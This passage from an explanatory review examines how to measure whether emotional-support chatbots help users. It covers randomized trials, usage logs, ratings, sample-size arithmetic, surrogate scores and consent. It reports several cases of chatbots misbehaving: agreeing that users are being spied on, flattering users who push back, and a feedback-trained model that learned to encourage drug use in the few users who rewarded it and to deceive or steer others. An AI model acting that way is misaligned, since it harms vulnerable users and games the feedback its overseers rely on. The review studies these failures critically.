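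| Talking about themselves | 18% | 4% |
| Open questions | 3% | 9% |

Helpers also spoke much less. Pairs still waiting for the course hardly changed, so the course was almost certainly responsible, though the evidence was too weak to be sure of this for open questions.

The people they talked to rated their progress with the problem higher, up from 5.4 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, while ratings in the waiting group stayed at 5.4. They didn't feel reliably closer to their partner or better supported, perhaps because they had already rated both highly. The researchers didn't test whether the sessions improved anyone's mental health.

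Even the higher progress ratings may not be due to better helping. Half of the ten lessons taught people how to talk about their own problems, so participants may have used their own 30 minutes better. They also knew they had taken the course, so they may have expected the later session to go well. And 30% of the pairs dropped out, often because they couldn't find the time or motivation. To test the helping skills alone, researchers would have to train only the helper and pair them with someone who didn't know about the training.

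### Whether better-scored replies lead to more improvement

The trial results above don't show whether participants who received higher-scoring replies improved more. Luettgau and colleagues had LLM judges score the transcripts and found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them more, but people who follow advice don't necessarily benefit from it.

In the Kai trial, students who reported a stronger alliance with the chatbot improved more, and the association was strong (standardized coefficient of 0.58). But the students rated both the alliance and their own symptoms, so this result has the same weakness as the correlations from psychotherapy research.

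A randomized trial can measure only the process of therapy. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a study by the company Limbic in which 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text-based therapy session. Limbic's AI system got higher ratings than 74% of top human sessions. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of how well each helper delivered the therapy, but the ratings don't measure whether clients recovered.

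How such chatbots help people is still unclear, even to companies developing them. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), Spring Health's pilot study of 125 users, notes that little is known about "which therapeutic processes contribute to clinical improvement".

A correlation between reply scores and improvement within a trial would be useful but inconclusive, because participants influence which replies they get. To avoid this problem, researchers have to randomly assign people to systems whose replies differ in quality and compare the outcomes. Fang and colleagues did something similar with their two voices, and Kirk and colleagues with their five versions of one model. In both trials, the more empathetic or warmer replies brought no measurable improvement in loneliness or emotional health, but neither trial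 studied people who had come for help.

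## Usage data and ratings from deployed AI systems

Most participants in the large chatbot trials had not come for help. AI companies have records of far more people who did than any trial could recruit. The records contain what users wrote and sometimes how they rated a reply, but rarely how they fared afterwards.

### Emotional tone in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations between people and Claude, the company's AI system. Software removed those in which people mainly wanted Claude to write something, such as a story or blog post. From the rest, it kept those in which people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total.

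To measure how users' tone changed, Anthropic's researchers took conversations with at least six user messages, excluding roleplay. A small language model rated the first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). On average, conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. The *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the most common result was no change and that large shifts in either direction were uncommon.

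Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but said it couldn't claim lasting benefits because it had measured only the language people used in single conversations. It didn't follow users over time, so it couldn't study dependence either. The study also left out delusions. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional beliefs. Average tone can improve slightly even if a few conversations do serious harm.

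The tone ratings also call for caution because the model was instructed to ignore the subject and judge only the emotion a person expressed. One example of a positive message in the instructions was "I feel such peace thinking about death". Someone who became calm after deciding to kill themselves could therefore be counted as having improved.

The score can also rise because of the usual order of a conversation. Anthropic notes that people may describe a problem negatively at first and more neutrally later. If a user's first three messages, about a breakup, are rated −0.5 and the last three, about finding a new apartment, are rated 0, the score rises by 0.5 even if the user feels no better.

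The selection probably also missed some supportive conversations. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often starts by accident, while people are using AI for a task. A filter based on a conversation's main purpose might miss one in which someone asks for help with a cover letter and then mentions crying every night.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues was part of a larger project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the other part, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations in 2024 and 2025. They looked for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or using affectionate language. They concentrated on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared its heaviest users with randomly chosen ones.

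Even among about 6,000 heavy users, the majority rarely or never showed most of these signs. Among the 10% who showed a given sign most often, a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore reveal little about the people likely to be most affected emotionally.

The researchers also surveyed users and compared about 400 people's answers with their conversations. Those who strongly agreed that ChatGPT was a friend sought support in 21.4% of their conversations, compared with 10.8% for those who strongly disagreed. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real about how people see ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether the conversations benefit them.

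Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each heavy user's daily rate of each sign of emotional use. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed more of these signs over time. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behavior or events in the users' lives had caused the increase. For example, someone whose parent has just died will probably seek more support from everyone, including a chatbot.

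### What a thumbs-up measures

Ratings might seem to solve part of this problem because users say for themselves whether a conversation was good. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who's in Charge?* by looking at conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

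Language models classified 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. In some, Claude agreed that people were spying on the user. In others, it wrote complete messages to romantic interests, which users seemed to send unchanged.

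The researchers then classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Among rated conversations, those with signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own got a thumbs-up less often than average.

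The study didn't follow the same people over time, so it doesn't show that users approve at first and change their minds later. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to find these conversations. The evidence that users approve of risky conversations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they later stop approving.

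Ratings are even less reliable for users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Their conversations received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, and most of these users expressed no regret. People who don't know that a conversation misled them can't report it, even if a researcher asks much later.

Claude displays a thumbs-up button under every reply, and pressing it records the user's approval at that moment. For example, a user might ask for a message to win back a former partner, like the draft and press thumbs-up. The user can judge whether the message expresses what they wanted to say, but even an honest rating can't reflect how the former partner will react or how the user will feel about having sent it, because the user doesn't know that yet.

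Users may also approve of replies that give in to them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude flattered the user or agreed too readily in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. A user who argues until Claude agrees may end the conversation in a better mood and give it a thumbs-up, so Claude could score higher on both measures by giving in. This matters more if a company trains its models on user approval.

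Ratings can miss improvements too. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. So the summaries didn't spoil ordinary conversations, but a company that relied on those preferences would see no reason to keep them.

The people who give ratings also don't represent all users. Anthropic points out that users are more likely to rate conversations they find very good or very bad. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the company can't say whether this was because of a change in Claude, in its users, or in which conversations people chose to rate.

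### Why a more positive ending is weak evidence of relief

Researchers can measure tone without asking anyone for a rating. But the last messages may only be polite thanks, as on Crisis Text Line. Users may be less polite to software, though many still thank it.

People who feel worse may also leave before their tone can show it. A study that requires six messages leaves out anyone who gives up in annoyance after two. Someone who gives up later stays in the data, but their last message comes before the reply that drove them away, so it can't show their disappointment with that reply.

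Even if everyone stayed and wrote exactly how they felt, distress would often fall without help, just as it does for people who contact a crisis line at their worst moment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If distress varies equally widely at both times, a simple formula gives the level to expect later without any help:

expected later distress = usual distress + *r* × (current distress − usual distress)

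Here *r* is the correlation between distress now and distress later. If *r* is 1, differences from the usual level persist completely, and if it is 0, they disappear. The table uses invented numbers for people whose usual distress is 4 out of 10, with *r* = 0.5 over one hour:

| Distress now | Expected distress in an hour without help | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
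| 2 | 3 | +1 |

Suppose people's distress score is 8 when they start chatting and averages 5.5 an hour later. The score has fallen by 2.5 points, but it would have fallen by 2 anyway, so the chatbot contributed only 0.5.

The table also shows that the people who start out worst will seem to benefit most. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an AI companion, found that mood improved most in conversations that people began anxious or dejected, while good moods more often stayed good. The researchers considered this consistent with the conversations helping people regulate their emotions. They may be right, but regression to the mean would produce much the same result.

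*MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared two versions of a stress management chatbot, one of which used data from a wearable device. Mood improved similarly during conversations with both, which shows that the wearable data added little to the improvement. But comparing two chatbots doesn't rule out that mood would have improved without either. Both versions may instead have helped about equally, perhaps because both guided users through reflection and coping skills.

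The wearable device also showed that users' heart rates were lower during conversations and fell slightly over the study. The researchers didn't attribute either change to the chatbot, because they had no comparison group for heart rate and hadn't adjusted for physical activity, which is usually low while people type.

### Following people across conversations

Companies could learn more by following the same users over several conversations. If a person thanks the chatbot on Monday and returns in despair on Tuesday, the thanks were a poor sign of lasting relief. But longer-term signals in the logs are also ambiguous.

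Return visits are the easiest form of usage to count. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of people who used AI for emotional support, 22 participants described feeling better during or after conversations, which the researchers think probably kept them coming back. However, one participant found it helpful simply "to type it all out", so the replies may contribute little even when people feel real relief. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it, although it was better only for those who had. People may therefore come to prefer AI support without benefiting more from it. Someone who never returns may have recovered, given up or switched to another chatbot.

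The amount of use is also hard to interpret as a measure of outcomes. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude. For example, well-being was associated with how intentionally people used AI. But people who already feel well may find it easier to use AI intentionally, so this association doesn't show that doing so improves well-being.

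Signs of dependence are more specific, but they are rare and therefore hard to count. According to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations that indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 attached users and about 10,000 others, so only 12% of those flagged would be attached. Users may also depend heavily on a chatbot without saying so, or exaggerate out of gratitude when they write that they couldn't manage without it.

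Chat logs record a user's contact with other people only when the user mentions it. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people said they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family, professionals or websites. The others may have talked to a friend without mentioning it. Logs also can't show whether the chatbot replaced contact that would otherwise have happened. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which two weeks without AI assistants made people less lonely and increased their in-person contact.

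Acting on a plan seems closer to an outcome, especially if the user returns to describe what happened, but it doesn't show that the plan helped. The people who regretted sending Claude's drafts had acted on a plan, and in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed advice without feeling better. Users who return may also differ from those who don't. Someone whose difficult talk with their mother went well may return to share the news, or may stay away because they no longer need the chatbot.

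### Privacy limits

Privacy rules limit what researchers can measure. Sharma and colleagues could analyze only single conversations, so they would miss any regret a user expressed in a new chat the next day. Their counts of users who had acted on distorted beliefs or against their own values are probably too low as a result. Anthropic's 2025 sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user on average in each category, so it couldn't show how most people changed from one conversation to the next either.

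Phang and colleagues followed people over time without anyone reading their conversations. They used software to label the conversations and stored only the labels, such as "seeking support", linked to an internal user number. But when a user's labels change, researchers can't go back to the text to find out why or to check whether the classifier made a mistake.

Researchers can check classifiers on conversations that users agree to share, as Anthropic did with 100 conversations. But users who agree may differ from those who don't, and users are probably least likely to share their most sensitive conversations.

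Even researchers with unrestricted access to a chatbot's logs couldn't learn from them what people would have done without it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance. Interviewers could learn what people did next, but those people would still have to guess what would have happened without Claude.

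## Designing an evaluation that measures outcomes

Randomly assigning people to two versions of a system provides the comparison that chat logs lack. Suppose a company runs a supportive AI system, version A, and has built version B, which asks what is behind a problem before it offers comfort or advice. (The company and all its results are invented.)

### One outcome, measured twice

The company chooses one main outcome before it sees any results. The outcome is each person's answer to "How distressed are you right now, from 0 to 10?", asked one hour after their first message. Asking at a fixed time is better than asking at the end of the conversation because B's questions may make conversations longer, and distress tends to fall with time whatever the helper does. It also reaches people who gave up after two replies and would never have seen a survey at the end.

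People also answer this question before the first reply, since even one reply could change their answer. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, and this baseline makes it more precise, because much of the variation in people's answers after an hour comes from how they felt when they arrived.

### Randomizing people, not messages

The company assigns each person to version A or B and keeps them on it if they return. If it picked a version at random for every message, both versions could affect a person's distress, and nobody could tell which had lowered it.

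*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that a test that sends two versions the same prewritten messages, though cheaper than a live experiment, can rank them in the opposite order. In Li's example, 100 people ask each version for help with a routine email. Both versions write a usable email 90% of the time, but the new version's emails are more often excellent, and people who get an excellent email come back with a harder request.

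| Second request | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests received | 80 | 10 |
| Success rate on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Difficult requests received | 10 | 80 |
| Success rate on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Overall success rate | 83% | 72% |

The new version is at least as good at both tasks, but a live experiment that counted successful replies would favor the old one. The same could happen with version B if its questions lead people to talk about worse problems, which are harder to answer well. So the company has to compare how distressed people are rather than the average quality of the replies they got.

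The number of people also determines how precise the result is. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Meta's chatbot by how often users reacted to a message with a heart. They randomized users but calculated significance as if a million messages per version were independent. One version got 9.7% more hearts (p = 0.034). If users sent ten messages each and each user's reactions had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, and p would be about 0.08.

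### How many answers the company needs

Suppose the company asked only whether the conversation helped, and wanted to detect a rise from 87% to 89%. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.113 for A and 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098 for B. With *n* answers per version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.211 ÷ *n*).

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Results vary around the true difference, so to have an 80% chance of exceeding that limit, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.02 gives

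*n* = 2.8² × 0.211 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,140 answers per version

If only 29% of people answer, as on Crisis Text Line, the company needs 4,140 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 14,300 conversations per version.

A 0-to-10 scale needs fewer people because a yes-or-no answer discards how much better or worse someone feels. If distress follows a bell curve and people say "yes" when it is below some cutoff, a rise from 87% to 89% corresponds to a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations. For a shift of *d* standard deviations, the rule for randomized trials, about 16 ÷ *d*² people per group, gains a factor for the baseline:

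*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the baseline and the later score. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 0.50 across 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. A correlation of 0.50 reduces the number of people needed by a quarter.

| Outcome | Answers per version | Conversations per version if 29% answer |
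|---|---|---|
| "Did this help?" | 4,140 | 14,300 |
| Distress after an hour, no baseline | 1,570 | 5,400 |
| Distress with a baseline, *ρ* = 0.5 | 1,180 | 4,100 |
| Distress with a baseline, *ρ* = 0.7 | 800 | 2,800 |

The right value of *ρ* for a single conversation is uncertain. Correlations are higher over short periods, and the shortest follow-up in those trials was a week. But if nearly everyone starts with a distress score of 8 or 9, the baseline will predict little.

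The company should adjust for the baseline score in a regression rather than subtract it from the final score. Regression multiplies the required sample size by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores. Subtraction multiplies it by 2 − 2*ρ*, which saves nothing at a correlation of 0.5 and, at 0.3, requires 40% more people than ignoring the baseline.

On a scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is a quarter of a point. If the company decides that a shift below half a point doesn't matter, it needs about 290 answers per version, or 1,000 conversations.

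### People who don't answer

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of missing answers. If 29% of people answer and 87% of them are positive, we know that 0.29 × 0.87 = 25% of all users felt helped. Anywhere from none to all of the other 71% may also have felt helped, so the true share lies between 25% and 96%. The width of this range is the share of people who didn't answer, and it stays the same even with a million conversations.

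The range for a difference between versions is even wider. With 87% positive answers for A and 89% for B, B could be anywhere from 70 percentage points worse than A to 72 points better. Those extremes are implausible, but a small change in who answers is enough to produce a false result. Suppose each version helps 600 of 1,000 people, and 240 of those 600 answer the survey. With A, 36 of the people it didn't help also answer, so 240 of 276 answers are positive (87%). With B, only 30 of the people it didn't help answer, so 240 of 270 answers are positive (89%). B scores higher only because six fewer of the people it didn't help answered the survey.

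The best remedy is to follow up with a random sample of those who didn't answer. Say the company picks 100 of them, calls or writes repeatedly, and reaches 80, of whom 50 felt helped. Then between 50 and 70 of the 100 felt helped, depending on the 20 it didn't reach. Ignoring sampling error, the share for all users is between 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 61% and 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.7 = 75%, a range of 14 points instead of 71.

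### Process measures and a minimum standard

The company also chooses a few process measures in advance, such as whether the system asked about the cause before giving advice, how often it repeated the same tactic in consecutive replies, and how many people disengaged. The first measure shows whether B works as designed. If B asks no more questions than A, equal outcomes are no evidence against asking questions.

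If the company tested 20 independent measures at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. With three, the chance would be 14%. Process measures can help explain a result, but the company shouldn't use them to choose between versions.

A good average score can't make up for a dangerous reply, so both versions have to pass a separate safety test before the experiment. A single reply that, for example, explains a method of suicide is enough to fail. An LLM judge can help reviewers choose which conversations to read. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the judge's scores for whole conversations agreed fairly well with a psychiatrist's (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not well enough for the judge to decide alone whether a version passes.

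Reviewers should keep reading flagged conversations during the experiment, but finding no dangerous replies proves little about rare failures. If they find none in *n* conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). For 4,100 conversations, that is about one in 1,400, so a service with a million conversations a month could have more than 700 with a dangerous reply.

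### Asking again two weeks later

Two weeks later, the company asks about distress again. It also asks whether people have acted on anything they discussed and whether they have talked to anyone else about it. B's questions might bring up something painful, so people feel no better after an hour but have told their family about it a week later. Or A's reassurance might work for an evening and then wear off.

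The company should decide beforehand what it will do if the two results disagree. Since the one-hour result is its main outcome, it could adopt B if people are less distressed after an hour and not noticeably worse after two weeks. It could then claim that B provides short-term relief, which may be enough on a bad night, but it could not claim a lasting benefit.

The later result will be less precise because fewer people will answer. Walters and colleagues also found that the correlation with baseline scores falls over time, so adjusting for the baseline will reduce the required sample size by less.

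### Whether a cheap score can replace the outcome

Few companies will want to repeat an outcome evaluation for every new version. They would rather use a substitute, such as an LLM judge, a simulated user's mood or a forecaster's estimate. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, as when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

The classic definition of a surrogate comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistics, a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. This requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. Once we know a conversation's judge score, also knowing whether the person talked to A or B should not improve our prediction of their distress. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports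 (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers these criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

A company choosing between versions needs evidence that changes in the evaluation score predict changes in the real outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats every past change to a product as one trial with two results, its effect on the score and its effect on the outcome. Schultzberg proves that a score can meet Prentice's condition within every trial and still fail to predict which changes help, and a score can also predict which changes help without meeting the condition. Agreement between a judge and clinicians on single replies doesn't show that the judge's scores predict which changes help, either.

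Suppose the company has live results for four earlier changes that nobody used to build or tune its judge:

| Earlier change | Change in judge score | Extra fall in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer wording | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Memory of earlier chats | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| More questions | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shorter replies | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Four changes form six pairs, and the judge ranks only two pairs correctly, fewer than the three we would expect from guessing. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't prove much, because random scores would put four changes in the right order once in 24 tries on average. The company needs results from many more changes.

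Noise can make a score look less predictive of the outcome than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on the outcome. But only 80% of the variation in the measured effects on the score is real, and only 50% for the outcome, so the observed figure is 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how precise each experiment was.

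Bias in the judge is harder to fix. Suppose 63% of A's replies and 65% of B's are good. The judge passes 90% of A's good replies but only 87% of B's, perhaps because it dislikes B's style, and it wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from both:

- A: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- B: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

B is better by 2 points but scores 0.25 lower, so judging more replies would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer.

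Even with a good score, a team would still need live experiments for most decisions. With the 60% relationship, a team that accepts a 10% risk of error could adopt changes that raise the measured score by at least 2.9 percentage points and reject those that lower it by at least 3.0, which would settle 20% of changes. Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real experiments with news headlines, using a language model to rate how informative each headline was. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks, although both measurements were fairly precise. An informative headline may not attract clicks, just as an empathetic reply may not relieve distress.

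Two versions of the same system are also especially hard to tell apart. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks, found that LLM judges ranked the full range of agents well (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94). Among the 11 best agents, which performed almost equally, the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.51 and not statistically significant.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes collecting the real outcome for a small share of conversations and learning which outcome usually goes with each judge score. Researchers then check a few more real outcomes for every new version. Suppose the scores predict that distress will fall by 2.0 points with version B, but it falls by 1.2 in a random sample of conversations. The predictions overstate the improvement by 0.8 points, so the company shouldn't rely on them for B.

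In a test with 4,961 prompts, ratings by GPT-5 stood in for real outcomes. With these ratings for 5% of the responses, this method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, and the check detected a deliberately unhelpful system. The test shows that one model's scores can predict another's, which is probably much easier than predicting distress.

Simulated users need the same check, especially since they tend to be more cooperative than people. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) simulated 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, gave each simulated user only information from before the experiment, and compared the simulated results with the real ones. A company could test a forecaster on its own past experiments in the same way.

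A score that passes validation can later stop predicting outcomes. A company that adopts versions on the score alone can't detect this, because it no longer collects the outcomes. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random share of the approved changes in a live experiment.

### When the measure becomes a training target

A company has to repeat the check after it trains a model to raise the score. Han and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a message will get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. The researchers then trained new versions of the chatbot to raise the predicted number.

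Users gave the most strongly trained version 28% more hearts, so the predictions still got the direction of the change right. But hearts had become a worse sign of a good conversation. People often give them when they say goodbye, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most strongly trained one scored 16% lower on helpfulness. If a company trained version B this way, B would probably ask fewer of the questions it was built to ask.

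*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots already in public use, describes the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so a model that predicts ratings scores long answers above questions. The developers decided not to use that model directly as a training reward. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as evidence that training for short-term approval causes trouble in real products too.

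An average can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in a booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

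If a version lowered distress by an extra 0.2 points for 98% of people and raised it by 5 points for the other 2%, the average would still improve by about 0.1. So the company should also compare how many people got much worse with each version.

Mood scores from simulated users are no safer as a target. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation, scored from 0 to 100. Its average score on their benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2. But by default, the same language model played the users in both training and the benchmark, so the trained model may partly have learned to please that simulator.

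About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied this share from 0 to 50% and tested the trained models on posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers added in training, the share of these people whom the models cleared of blame rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Asking to be told if they were wrong barely reduced the increase, which was 11 points for people who asked and 13 points for people who didn't. Training without validation-seekers produced no increase. Common benchmarks for empathy and flattery did not detect the change.

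To avoid such problems, the company should not train on its main outcome. Even that outcome can still be gamed, because telling someone that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault may well lower their distress for an hour. The question two weeks later is harder to game, which is another reason to ask it.

### Consent and people in crisis

In January 2023, Rob Morris, co-founder of the peer support service Koko, announced that it had used GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Morris said people rated the AI-generated messages higher than those written only by humans, but that the support "didn't work" once they learned about the AI. Critics objected that Koko had tested a language model on vulnerable people without proper consent. Morris told Gizmodo Australia that users knew about the AI because the service explained it when they joined and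 labeled the messages. Gizmodo reports that the experiment neither needed nor received approval from an ethics board, since private companies outside formal medical settings have few such obligations.

The company in the example should get an independent ethics review even if no law requires it. It should ask for consent in plain words when people sign up, say that the helper is an AI system, and let them refuse without losing access. Someone who writes during a crisis can't be expected to decide whether to join a study. If they haven't already agreed, they should get the usual service and stay out of the experiment.

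Asking about distress also creates a duty to act on the answers. If 2,400 people reply after two weeks and 2% say they are thinking of killing themselves, 48 people need a prompt response from a trained person. The company has to arrange this before it sends the first question.

An independent group should review the results during the experiment and be able to stop it. Its threshold for stopping needs to be stricter than the usual 5% significance level, because applying that level at each of five reviews raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14%. The group may reasonably accept more false alarms when checking for serious harm.

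Randomly assigning people to versions is acceptable only if nobody knows which version is better and both meet the minimum standard. It is unacceptable to leave suicidal people without an answer to create a comparison group, or to turn off crisis detection to find out how much it matters. If experts already know that one reply is dangerous, no experiment is needed. When a service can't offer something to everyone, drawing lots is a fair way to choose who gets it. For example, if staff can call back only 200 of 400 people who would like a call, and none of the 400 is in immediate danger, the service can choose by lot and later compare the two groups to see whether the calls helped.
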